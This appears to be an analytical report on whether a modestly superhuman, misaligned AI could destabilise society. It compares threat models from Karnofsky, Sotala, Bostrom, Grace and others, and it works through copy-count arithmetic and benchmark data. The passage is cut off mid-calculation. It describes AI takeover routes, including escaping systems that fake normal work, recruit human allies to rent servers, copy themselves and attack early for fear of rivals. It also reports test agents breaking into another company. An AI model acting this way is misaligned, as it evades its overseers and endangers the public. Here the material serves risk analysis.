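# Whether a Modestly Superhuman, Misaligned AI Could Destabilise Society, and How Far Intelligence Can Scale

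## The claim, the argument for it and the question about scale

A modestly superhuman AI is a system somewhat better than the best people at most cognitive work, or far better at a few kinds of it, but not more capable than all human institutions combined. Some people who worry about AI argue that such a system could destabilise society if it pursued aims nobody intended. Their claim does not require a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. People often confuse this claim with the separate question of how far intelligence can rise above the human level before physics, computation or something else stops it.

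The more familiar warning assumes a huge gap between AI and human intelligence. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of differences in opinion about AI risk, maps speakers' chains of reasoning. One pessimistic chain, with 14 instances from 12 speakers, starts from AI systems that become "vastly more capable" and pursue aims at odds with human survival. Another, from four speakers, relies on an entity so much more intelligent than people that they cannot control it. Anyone who doubts that machines will get that far can reject both arguments at the first step. The claim about modestly superhuman systems is meant to work without that step. It also fits the uneven way AI abilities arrive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence, in a post quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

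### Models, agents and unintended aims

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its day. It is stored as a file of numbers, which are the settings of a very large neural network. A company adjusts these numbers over a long and expensive training run until the network's outputs score well on text, code and other material. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run many copies of the model at once.

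An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it act. The software gives the model a task and tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. With a chatbot, a person reads the answer and decides what to do, whereas an agent can send an email or delete a database before anyone has read that step.

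A system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *Misalignment or misuse* (2025) uses nearly the same definition, and contrasts misalignment with the case of a fully aligned system that does what people want when what they want is harmful. Misalignment can arise because developers mostly train a network by rewarding outputs that score well instead of writing aims into it. The network can learn something that fits the score in training but later departs from what the developers wanted. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains the example of a system whose formal objective is to prove a mathematical conjecture. It searches for plans that raise the probability of a proof, so a plan to seize other people's computers scores well if it would raise that probability. The system may even have an accurate model of what its designers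 wanted, but that knowledge has no effect unless the search is aimed at satisfying those wishes. A system needs neither malice nor consciousness to be misaligned, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the belief that consciousness is necessary as a common misconception. Agents have already misbehaved in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face.

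### The destabilisation argument

Put as a list of premises, the argument runs:

1. Developers can build systems modestly above human level and run them in large numbers.
2. Some of those systems may pursue unintended aims.
3. Copying and speed turn a modest advantage into a large capability.
4. That capability gives power over society.
5. Society does not stop the systems in time.

Therefore serious destabilisation is possible even if intelligence rises little further.

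Holden Karnofsky's 2022 post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, offers some arithmetic for premises 1 and 3. He assumes a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so when training ends the owner has enough computers to run a great many copies. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that there could be several hundred million copies, each running for about a year. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He then asks readers to imagine a population of skilled people on another planet, comparable in size to ours, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. The estimate is a projection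 for a system arriving around 2036, so the exact number is not very reliable, but the argument depends only on training taking far more computing power than running a copy.

Karnofsky, however, assumes the hostility. He begins with AI systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason" and leaves the reason for later essays, so his numbers don't support premise 2. He also assumes that the copies cooperate, which premise 2 doesn't establish. A million systems with a million different stray aims would cause trouble, perhaps a great deal of it, but they would not act as a coordinated force.

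Kaj Sotala's argument for dangerous capability doesn't rely on large numbers. In a 2018 blog post, *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, he names social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as "crucial capabilities", meaning abilities that would be enough to inflict major damage. A system could have one of them and be unremarkable at everything else. How much skill makes it dangerous depends on how good the defences are. A level of skill in biological warfare that would be catastrophic in one decade might be manageable in a later one if people had got better at stopping outbreaks. Sotala adds that whoever controls the arsenal of a nuclear power could start a world war with "no superhuman smarts needed". That is true, but this person's power comes from an office rather than any ability, so the example supports premise 4 less than it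 seems to.

Five premises are less likely to hold together than any one is alone. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 50% each, the figure drops to about 3%. These probabilities are invented to show how quickly the product falls. But the conclusion is only that the outcome is possible, and a few per cent is enough for that. Sotala would also object to treating each premise as something that holds or fails as a whole. His scenarios are disjunctive, meaning that any one of several could do the damage, so a capability premise that fails for cyberwarfare might still hold for biology.

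### The scaling argument

The argument that intelligence can go much further has four premises:

- A. The human brain is far from the physical limits on thinking machines.
- B. More computation and better methods keep adding ability.
- C. The tasks that matter reward the extra ability.
- D. Nothing stops the climb early.

Therefore AI can rise far above the human level, perhaps all the way to superintelligence.

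Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, asked how likely it is that AI will cross the gap from amoeba to village idiot "and then stop at the level of human genius" (quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). His question shows at most that stopping exactly at our level would be a coincidence. AI could still stop somewhat above it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* goes further and finds no reason to think that intelligence has any limit at all. Even someone who expects rapid growth need not accept this. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, accepts that physical and theoretical limits "definitely exist" and argues only that they may be too far off to matter in practice.

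In a stronger version of Premise B, AI itself supplies the better methods. The philosopher David Chalmers presented this in 2010 as an argument resembling mathematical induction. If one system can design a slightly more capable successor, and that successor can do the same, then after enough generations the result is superintelligent. The argument works only if a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system, an assumption Chalmers called the proportionality thesis.

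The computer scientist Toby Walsh doubts this. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he observes that AI methods tend to improve quickly at first and slowly afterwards. If a system's first improvement is half its starting level, and each later improvement is half the one before, it can improve forever without exceeding double its starting level, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … approaches 2. Yampolskiy replies that diminishing returns need not have a finite total. The terms of the harmonic series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … also shrink, but their sum eventually exceeds any given number.

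Both are right about their series. The harmonic series grows without limit, but very slowly, taking 31 terms to pass 4 and 12,367 terms to pass 10. It therefore gives little support to the view that intelligence will climb fast. Neither series was fitted to any data about AI.

Walsh's second quibble is that exponential growth on one measure of intelligence is linear growth on the logarithm of that measure. The phrase "ten times as intelligent as a person" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a scale. Performance on particular tasks is easier to define, and premise C is about such tasks.

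### What the two arguments owe each other

The destabilisation argument depends very little on the scaling argument. It requires AI to reach human-level ability and go slightly past it, and Karnofsky would drop even the second requirement. If progress stopped permanently just above the level of the best human experts, premises 1 to 5 would be no stronger or weaker.

Walsh treats the two questions separately. He thinks runaway growth is improbable, but he predicted in 2016 that superhuman AI was 30 or 40 years away, and he expected "even quite limited AI" to have a large impact on war.

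Scale changes how bad things could get and whether anyone could put them right afterwards. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several AI systems escape, none of them enormously capable, and each turns on people early because a stronger rival might otherwise move first. They do catastrophic damage before society contains them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a school of thought, under the heading of out-of-control superintelligence, which expects that nobody would ever regain control once a superintelligence had escaped.

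How fast AI improves bears on premise 5, about whether society reacts in time. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that if AI systems about as good as people at software engineering and computer security exist for several years before wildly superhuman ones, the superhuman systems will arrive in a world that already has the weaker ones. Defenders would have had time to use them. Slower progress would also leave more years in which the weaker systems could go wrong, so it would not by itself ensure safety.

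### From Good's machine to lesser thresholds

Worry about machines overtaking people is older than the electronic computer. In 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in *Darwin among the Machines* that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world and its inhabitants. According to the timeline in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Alan Turing thought in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, and the statistician I. J. Good had described a runaway in machine intelligence by 1959.

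Good's famous statement came a few years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion" and that human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Walsh and a Gizmodo article both quote the passage but stop just before that condition. Although writers on AI risk often quote Good, he strongly favoured building the machine, and his abstract opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building one early. He also thought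 it more probable than not that one would exist within the twentieth century, a forecast that Vinge (1993) repeats in *Technological Singularity* and that proved wrong.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed Good's speculation into a detailed argument about risk. Sotala reduces its core to two steps, that an AI could become superintelligent and that superintelligence would let it take over the world. Bostrom calls enough superiority to achieve complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage".

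Sotala added a lower threshold to Bostrom's, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, whether or not the AI dominates it. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter behind his blog post, he wrote that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. Karnofsky's essay followed in 2022. The summary of a 2023 interview by Wiblin and Harris, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, presents an AI "population explosion" as a worry alongside superintelligence.

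Also in 2022, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which sets out what she took to be the basic case for existential risk from AI and the gaps she saw in it. Grace (2022) uses "superhuman" to mean only somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is far below Good's machine. Her version of the case allows that destruction could come from ideas available to "minds only mildly beyond our own".

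### Who doubts which premise

Grace's list covers nearly every premise of both arguments. She calls the risk a reasonable concern but says she cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. She argues against the case for existential catastrophe, a far more extreme outcome than destabilisation, so an objection that succeeds there may be less effective against the weaker conclusion.

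On premise 1, the writers here mostly accept that somebody will build modestly superhuman systems, but Grace questions the large numbers. She suggests that AI might for a long time do only a tiny share of the world's cognitive work, mostly on the tasks people meant it for.

She raises more objections to premise 2. A system can be useful without looking for every opportunity to advance a goal; it could tidy a house using something like reflexes. Systems that learn human values from examples might also get close enough to them, much as image generators rarely produce a face without a nose. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes her conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is nil.

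Against premise 3, Grace argues that one mind somewhat better than John von Neumann's should not be expected to outdo a whole society. Von Neumann was about as clever as people get, and the Manhattan Project still took a hundred thousand people several years with him on it. The obvious reply is that an AI could be copied many times, and Grace allows that many systems together could make great progress. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* questions how much the copies would help, because hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year would be a management problem that nobody knows how to solve, and they might be of little use outside certain sectors. Its author claims no specialist expertise and still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible.

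Two sources give reason to doubt premise 4. Grace notes that the cleverest people do not run the world (Mensa, the high-IQ society, "isn't a major force"), and that money, allies and legal rights matter a great deal. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) sets out models in which even a vastly stronger, misaligned AI has reasons to spare humanity, for instance because people can credibly sanction it or because it competes with rival AIs for what people produce. The paper's point is that misalignment and a great disparity in strength do not "guarantee" catastrophe, but the destabilisation argument was never that they do.

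As for premise 5, Grace expects distrust to keep AI agents out of jobs where trust matters. She also observes that her basic case, with "corporation" in place of "AI", would prove that corporations doom us, whereas people more or less keep them in check. Karnofsky believes that civilisation is "pretty robust", because it came through two world wars without seeming close to collapse. But he does not think people could simply switch AI systems off, because the systems could fake normal work on a company's own machines or recruit human allies to rent servers for them. Warning signs might not help much either, since revolutions have those too and still break out quickly.

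The scaling argument has fewer critics in this group, and they mostly don't dispute premise A, about the brain. Walsh grants that the limits on an electronic machine are probably much higher than those on a brain. Grace doubts premise C for some kinds of task. Nobody will ever beat a competent adult at tic-tac-toe, and AI probably cannot forecast the weather much further ahead than people do. She guesses that plenty of headroom (the gap between the best human performance and the best possible) remains overall. Walsh disagrees with the argument's supporters about premise D. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to a limit, but little reason to think the limit is far above us.

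## What "modestly superhuman" and "disrupting the status quo" mean

The claim that a modestly superhuman AI could destabilise society is vague about what the AI does better than people, which people it outperforms, and how much damage counts as destabilising. Two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about the claim because they interpret these terms differently.

### Better in what way, and than whom

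*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes his three forms of superintelligence, which also work as categories for smaller advantages. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, so it does best on jobs that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals can't. The summary compares the three forms to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

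These advantages help with different jobs. Someone who works at ten times normal speed will find a fact on the internet in about a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching in parallel will be only a bit faster than one, unless they find a clever way to divide the search. Bostrom thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so in the long run they could all do the same things. A system with only a small advantage may not have enough time for this, since people can react while it builds the other forms.

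Quality is the hardest of these to define. In the Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry *Quality superintelligence*, Pablo and Leo add the condition that the system be at least as fast as a typical human mind, which excludes a machine that needs a century for each brilliant idea.

The comparison group matters just as much. Pablo, in *Speed superintelligence*, uses a typical human mind as the baseline, whereas Grace uses "superhuman" to mean better than the most capable human. A decent club chess player can beat a typical adult, for example, but isn't superhuman by Grace's definition.

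An institution such as a central bank or an army has specialists, records, money and legal powers, and it can work on one problem for years, but it reacts slowly. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target shop. The company reacts no faster than whichever employee is nearby, and any cleverness the organisation adds comes from procedures it set months or years earlier. An AI could therefore beat an institution over an afternoon but lose to it over a year. A modestly superhuman system is by definition less capable than all human institutions together, but it could still outmatch a particular company or a small state.

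### The objection that intelligence is not one quantity

Some critics think that no definition of this kind can work. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept". He gives the example of an octopus, a horse and a parrot, which no existing measurement can rank by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is unintelligent in most other respects. Kelly also believes that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist would.

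He is right that there is no single ranking, but he grants most of the destabilisation argument's premises. He accepts that machines already exceed people on some dimensions, such as arithmetic and memory, and expects them to exceed us on many more. He also observes that, two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. That is true, but power looms and tanks still upended many lives. Sotala similarly answers that an AI need not be superintelligent in every dimension, "just the ones we care about".

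The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dislike the word "intelligence" for a different reason. In passages quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they call it a "slippery" concept that has clouded people's reasoning, and they replace it with capability and power. Capability is what a system can do on a task, and power is the ability to change one's environment. A firm could own an extremely capable system and give it no authority. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and directing AI to become a growing share of human work. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful.

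None of this rules out the claim that, with given tools and a given budget, a system does a particular job better, faster or more cheaply than a particular group of people. Someone could test whether a model finds exploitable flaws in hospital software faster than the best security teams without any theory of intelligence. Testing whether the model is twice as intelligent as a person would require such a theory. A system's success at mathematics also doesn't show that it will be good at persuasion. So whoever makes the destabilisation argument has to name the tasks that matter and produce evidence for each one. This makes the argument longer and easier to check, but it doesn't refute it.

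### Why "modest" depends on the scale

Even on one task, an advantage can look small or large depending on how one measures it. The Elo system for rating chess players shows this exactly. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the formula gives

$$\text{odds of winning} = 10^{D/400} \text{ to } 1, \qquad \text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}}$$

where a draw counts as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of about 91%.

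Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that Elo ratings derive from a more basic measure, the strength that the Bradley–Terry model gives each player. The odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, with constants chosen to match an older rating system, so adding 400 points multiplies the strength by ten.

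Suppose a chess program starts level with some fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year:

| Years | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 6 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The three columns describe the same program, but its rating rises in a straight line, its odds grow exponentially and its expected score flattens out. Ord complains that papers contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, when they could equally well call the chess progress exponential.

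Whether AI is improving exponentially depends on how one measures it. Kelly writes that there is "zero evidence" of exponential improvement on any measure, but a suitable choice of measure would supply it. An enthusiast who points to an exponential curve hasn't shown much either without explaining why that scale is the right one. Ord finds no agreement on which scale is right. People also disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, thinks it is the efficiency with which a system learns new abilities, so two systems with equal skill could differ greatly in intelligence. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, a ranking would not measure how far apart they are.

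When judging danger, it makes sense to measure differences in ability by their consequences. Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the whole thing. A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time will finish the job 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), while one who gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it 82% of the time. The difference between these workers is hard to notice in a single step, but over 100 steps the first succeeds about once in 170 attempts and the second more than once in three.

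Whether the better worker is only modestly better depends on the measure. They are four percentage points more reliable at each step, make a fifth as many mistakes, and can take on a job five times as long with the same chance of success. For an even chance, the limit is about 14 steps at 95% reliability and 69 steps at 99%. The success rates for whole jobs assume that mistakes are independent and that nobody catches them. If each worker notices and repairs half of their mistakes, the success rates on the 20-step job become 60% and 90%, and the gap narrows. A small advantage per step therefore matters most in long jobs where errors are hard to undo.

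### Where current systems stand

The research organisation METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR measures this using over a hundred software tasks.

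Progress by this measure has been very fast. In METR's (2026) January table, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR could not give a more precise figure because, as Ord notes, the longest tasks in the set take a person 16 hours.

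The estimates depend on how METR measures them as well as on the model. When METR changed to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from about 138 minutes to 214, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A correction in March then lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. These revisions are far too small to explain the overall rise, but they are large enough that a difference of a third between two models means little.

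A system with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the jobs that take an expert 16 hours, so it doesn't match the expert on them. If mistakes came at a steady rate, as in the 20-step example, its horizon would be about 5 hours at 80% reliability and about 14 minutes at 99%. A 50% success rate may be plenty for an attacker who can try again, but it is poor for an AI that has to avoid detection throughout a long plan.

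Ord imagines a system with an infinite time horizon, which would never fail at the kind of tasks METR uses. But it might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples or creative work, none of which those tasks test.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing the ability to learn. It consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that the player has to work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Whether the best system lags behind people on this test therefore depends on whether the surrounding software counts as part of the system. The lower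 score is fairer for comparing models, but the higher one matters more for risk, because a misaligned agent would have whatever software its developer had given it.

AI's lead over people is less in doubt in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest set of research-level problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems, and that Epoch considered the test too easy to tell the best models apart. Few mathematicians could work in all the fields the problems cover, so the best system is probably ahead of any one person on problems with a checkable answer. The test doesn't measure the ability to choose which problems are worth solving.

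The best systems of autumn 2026 can reasonably be called modestly superhuman if the term means far better than people at a few kinds of cognitive work. These tests do not show that the systems are somewhat better than people at most kinds.

### A ladder of disruption

"Destabilise society" needs the same treatment. Harm from a misaligned AI could fall on any of four rungs:

- A contained incident, which people put right by ordinary means. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 belongs here.
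- Lasting damage to an institution or a sector, such as a payments network that customers never trust again.
- A major strategic advantage, Sotala's threshold of catastrophic risk to society.
- A decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's threshold of world domination.

An expensive incident can still be contained. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, mentions the WannaCry cyberattack on Britain's National Health Service, which cost £92 million and involved no AI. The health service kept running. Sotala defines "catastrophic" as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years of the covid pandemic. Most governments and economies survived that, so a catastrophe in Sotala's sense need not bring society down.

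The ladder mixes events (an incident and lasting damage) with a strategic advantage, which is a position that an AI holds and might never use. An AI could have a major strategic advantage for years without anyone dying.

#### Why Sotala added a threshold

Bostrom's threshold naturally suggests that an AI that will one day be able to take over the world has every reason to behave well until then. On this view, a failed attempt that kills millions is unlikely, because a sufficiently clever AI would not try before it could succeed.

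The assumption fails in Sotala's scenario of several AIs that each fear a rival will move first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI would have a 5% chance of success if it moved now. Waiting a year would raise that to 40% if no rival had moved first, but there is a 90% chance that one would have. Waiting therefore gives it a 4% chance overall (0.1 × 0.4), so it moves now. It has a 95% chance of failing, and a failed attempt at world domination could still do enormous damage. Sotala suggests that the AI might want only to reach a position where a stronger AI couldn't stop it, not to dominate the world.

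The reasoning holds only for an AI that plans ahead, cares a great deal about some unintended aim and has noticed its rivals, and it doesn't establish how likely such an AI is. It does show that the most dangerous moment may come well before any AI could take over the world, so a threshold set at domination would miss it. Sotala adds that a catastrophe short of extinction could lead to a worse one, because the institutions that should deal with the next out-of-control AI would already be struggling.

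#### Crucial capabilities

Sotala reads Bostrom's argument as depending on superintelligence because a superintelligence is assumed to have the abilities needed to take over the world. He argues that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even though it would not count as superintelligent. He calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and does not claim that manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare are the only ones.

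This divides the question about intelligence into narrower questions about how good an AI would have to be at each capability to cause an incident, do lasting damage or threaten catastrophe. The answers will differ between capabilities. Moderately skilled hackers have caused many incidents, but a catastrophe by hacking alone would require disabling systems that many millions of people need to stay alive, and preventing their recovery. In biology, the gap between an incident and a catastrophe may be smaller, because a disease spreads without further help from whoever released it.

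#### An AI that wrecks a society and dies with it

Imagine a misaligned AI that releases an engineered disease, killing twenty million people around the world. The survivors trace the AI to its data centres and destroy them, and every copy is gone within a month.

The AI had a major strategic advantage and used it, but it never came near world domination, so its advantage was not decisive. If a decisive strategic advantage were the only threshold, this case would be grouped with the harmless ones, even though people died. What happened to the AI afterwards does not make those deaths less serious.

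In a smaller version of the example, the AI attacks one country of five million people, whose government and economy collapse and do not recover. The rest of the world is unharmed. This is much worse than damage to a single sector, but it falls short of Sotala's ten million deaths and is not global. Most people would still say that the AI had destabilised a society. The claim that a modestly superhuman AI could destabilise a society is therefore weaker, and easier to establish, than the claim that it could gain a major strategic advantage.

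An AI needs electricity and working computers as much as people need food, so one with long-term plans has a real reason not to destabilise the society that supplies them. That reason would not stop an AI that expects to lose everything to a rival anyway, one whose aim is complete once the damage is done, or one that makes a mistake, as modestly superhuman systems would.

### Sudden and accumulating harm

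All the examples so far involve an AI that does something terrible at a particular moment. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and sets another beside it. In the conventional decisive story, one misaligned superintelligence causes an abrupt catastrophe. It has access to almost everything, each resource it seizes helps it to seize the next, and nothing pushes back. On her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. (Her "decisive" refers mainly to suddenness and Bostrom's to superiority. An AI could acquire a decisive strategic advantage quite slowly.)

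Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a scenario set in 2040. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, household devices are full of security holes, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People could live with any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, already shaky markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information riot. Regional conflicts grow into wars that no one can stop.

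She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that no earlier civilisation was so interconnected, and cites how quickly covid became a global emergency. This supports the claim that damage would spread better than the claim that it would be permanent, and covid is an odd example of permanent damage because the world recovered. However, the objection is about existential catastrophe, and a collapse that took a century to repair would easily count as destabilisation.

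In Bales's "polycrisis" model, AI causes several kinds of harm, and some of them reduce society's ability to deal with the rest, so a society that could cope with any one of them might not cope with all of them at once. Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state. Emergencies use up people and money, as covid did in Britain, where the health system had little spare capacity at peak times. The rich can buy their way out of many problems, so those with the most power to act have less reason to. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

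Bales acknowledges that AI could strengthen defences against cyberattack, and that a dramatic accident might frighten governments into regulating properly, which would reduce other harms. He leaves these effects out because he is asking how things could go badly wrong. His argument therefore shows that a polycrisis is possible, but not whether the bad interactions would outweigh the good ones.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that might not feel like a crisis. It argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to do the work. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending.

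If AI does the work more cheaply, that second support disappears. Wages shrink, so businesses have less reason to make what households want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens think. A firm that insists on keeping people in charge loses business to firms that do not, and those firms can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. In the milder version, people remain comfortable but no longer decide much. In the harsher version, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

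The systems involved need only be better value than people, not modestly superhuman in quality. An AI as good as an office worker at a hundredth of the cost would be enough. The weak point in this argument is that the process would take years, during which people would still have votes and property they could use to protect their position. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic pressure would push politics and culture in the same direction, so each safeguard would weaken as people came to rely on it. That is plausible, but nobody has yet seen an economy that doesn't need human labour, so there is little evidence either way.

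These accounts differ in whether they need AI systems with aims that nobody intended:

| Account | Pace | Misaligned aims? | Superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive catastrophe, in the usual version that Kasirzadeh describes | Sudden | Needed | Needed |
| Sotala's AIs that act early for fear of rivals | Sudden | Needed | Not needed |
| Kasirzadeh's accumulating harm | Slow, then a collapse | Not needed | Not needed |
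| Bales's polycrisis | Slow | Needed only if it ends in an AI takeover | Not needed |
| Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it | Slow | Not needed | Not needed |

The destabilisation argument assumes misalignment, so of these accounts it most resembles Sotala's. If developers found a way to make every AI do exactly what its owner wanted, the destabilisation argument would fail, but the gradual disempowerment argument would be unaffected. "Gradual Disempowerment" states that aligning individual systems is "not sufficient". Bales assumes that there will be no AI agents with insatiable aims, and still describes ways AI could lead to catastrophe, such as a few people or states using it to gain lasting control over everyone else.

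Slow and sudden harms can also combine. Bales thinks that an AI takeover would be easier during a polycrisis. By then people might have handed AI systems much of the power they would otherwise have to seize, and a society with failing institutions would be slower to notice the danger and agree on a response. An AI too weak to overthrow a stable society might therefore overthrow one in crisis, so how far above human level an AI must be to be dangerous depends partly on the condition of the society it is in.

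## How copying, speed and coordination enlarge a small advantage

Premise 3 of the destabilisation argument is that copying and speed turn a modest advantage into a large capability. Whether they do depends on how many copies the available chips can run, how fast the copies work and how much each extra copy adds.

### Why trained software multiplies so easily

A hospital that wants another surgeon has to wait years for someone to train. An AI company can duplicate a model by copying a file, and the new copy has all the skills of the old one as soon as it starts. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, the researcher Carl Shulman says that anyone who has a piece of software can copy it freely, but that with hardware the amount of money spent matters. The number of copies therefore depends on the chips and electricity available to run them, and hardly at all on how hard the skill was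 to produce.

Copies can also share what they learn. A company can collect records of its agents' work, train the model further on the useful records and replace every copy with the updated version. Copies can then solve problems they never encountered themselves. This takes time because a model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. It is quicker for one copy to write notes that the others read. People do this too, but a model can read a notebook's worth of notes in seconds.

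Copying could also make misaligned systems more likely to act together, because copies of one model are much more likely to share an aim than systems that different companies trained separately. A million copies of one model come from one training run, so an unintended aim that the run produced is probably in all of them. They might still fail to cooperate. If the aim were "keep this particular copy running", for example, the copies would be rivals.

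### How many copies there could be

The working behind Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies is in a footnote to his essay on Cold Takes. He assumes that training the system takes 10³⁰ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that one copy at work uses 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing that went into training would then pay for

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years of work.}$$

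The 300 million years of work translate into 300 million workers for a year only if the training run lasted about a year. If the company trained the model in three months, it must have four times as much hardware and could run over a billion copies at once.

Both inputs are guesses. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, which raises the number of copies. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would raise it further, though the system would then arrive later. He also treats the result as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more chips and look for ways to run more copies on the same chips.

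Developers might instead run such systems on only a tiny share of the world's computers. Karnofsky, borrowing a phrase from Shulman, describes that situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that escaped could recruit a few human allies, rent servers and copy itself many times, since the rest of the world's computers could still run it.

A calculation for a large data centre of the present day gives a smaller number. Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of text averaging a bit less than a word, and

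$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{usable operations per second}}{\text{operations per token} \times \text{tokens per second}}$$

Assume that:

- the data centre has 200,000 chips, all of them running copies of one model;
- each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second;
- the chips achieve 10% of that, because they spend much of their time waiting for data;
- each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations, which fits a model that uses 100 billion of its settings per token, with one multiplication and one addition for each;
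- each copy writes 50 tokens a second.

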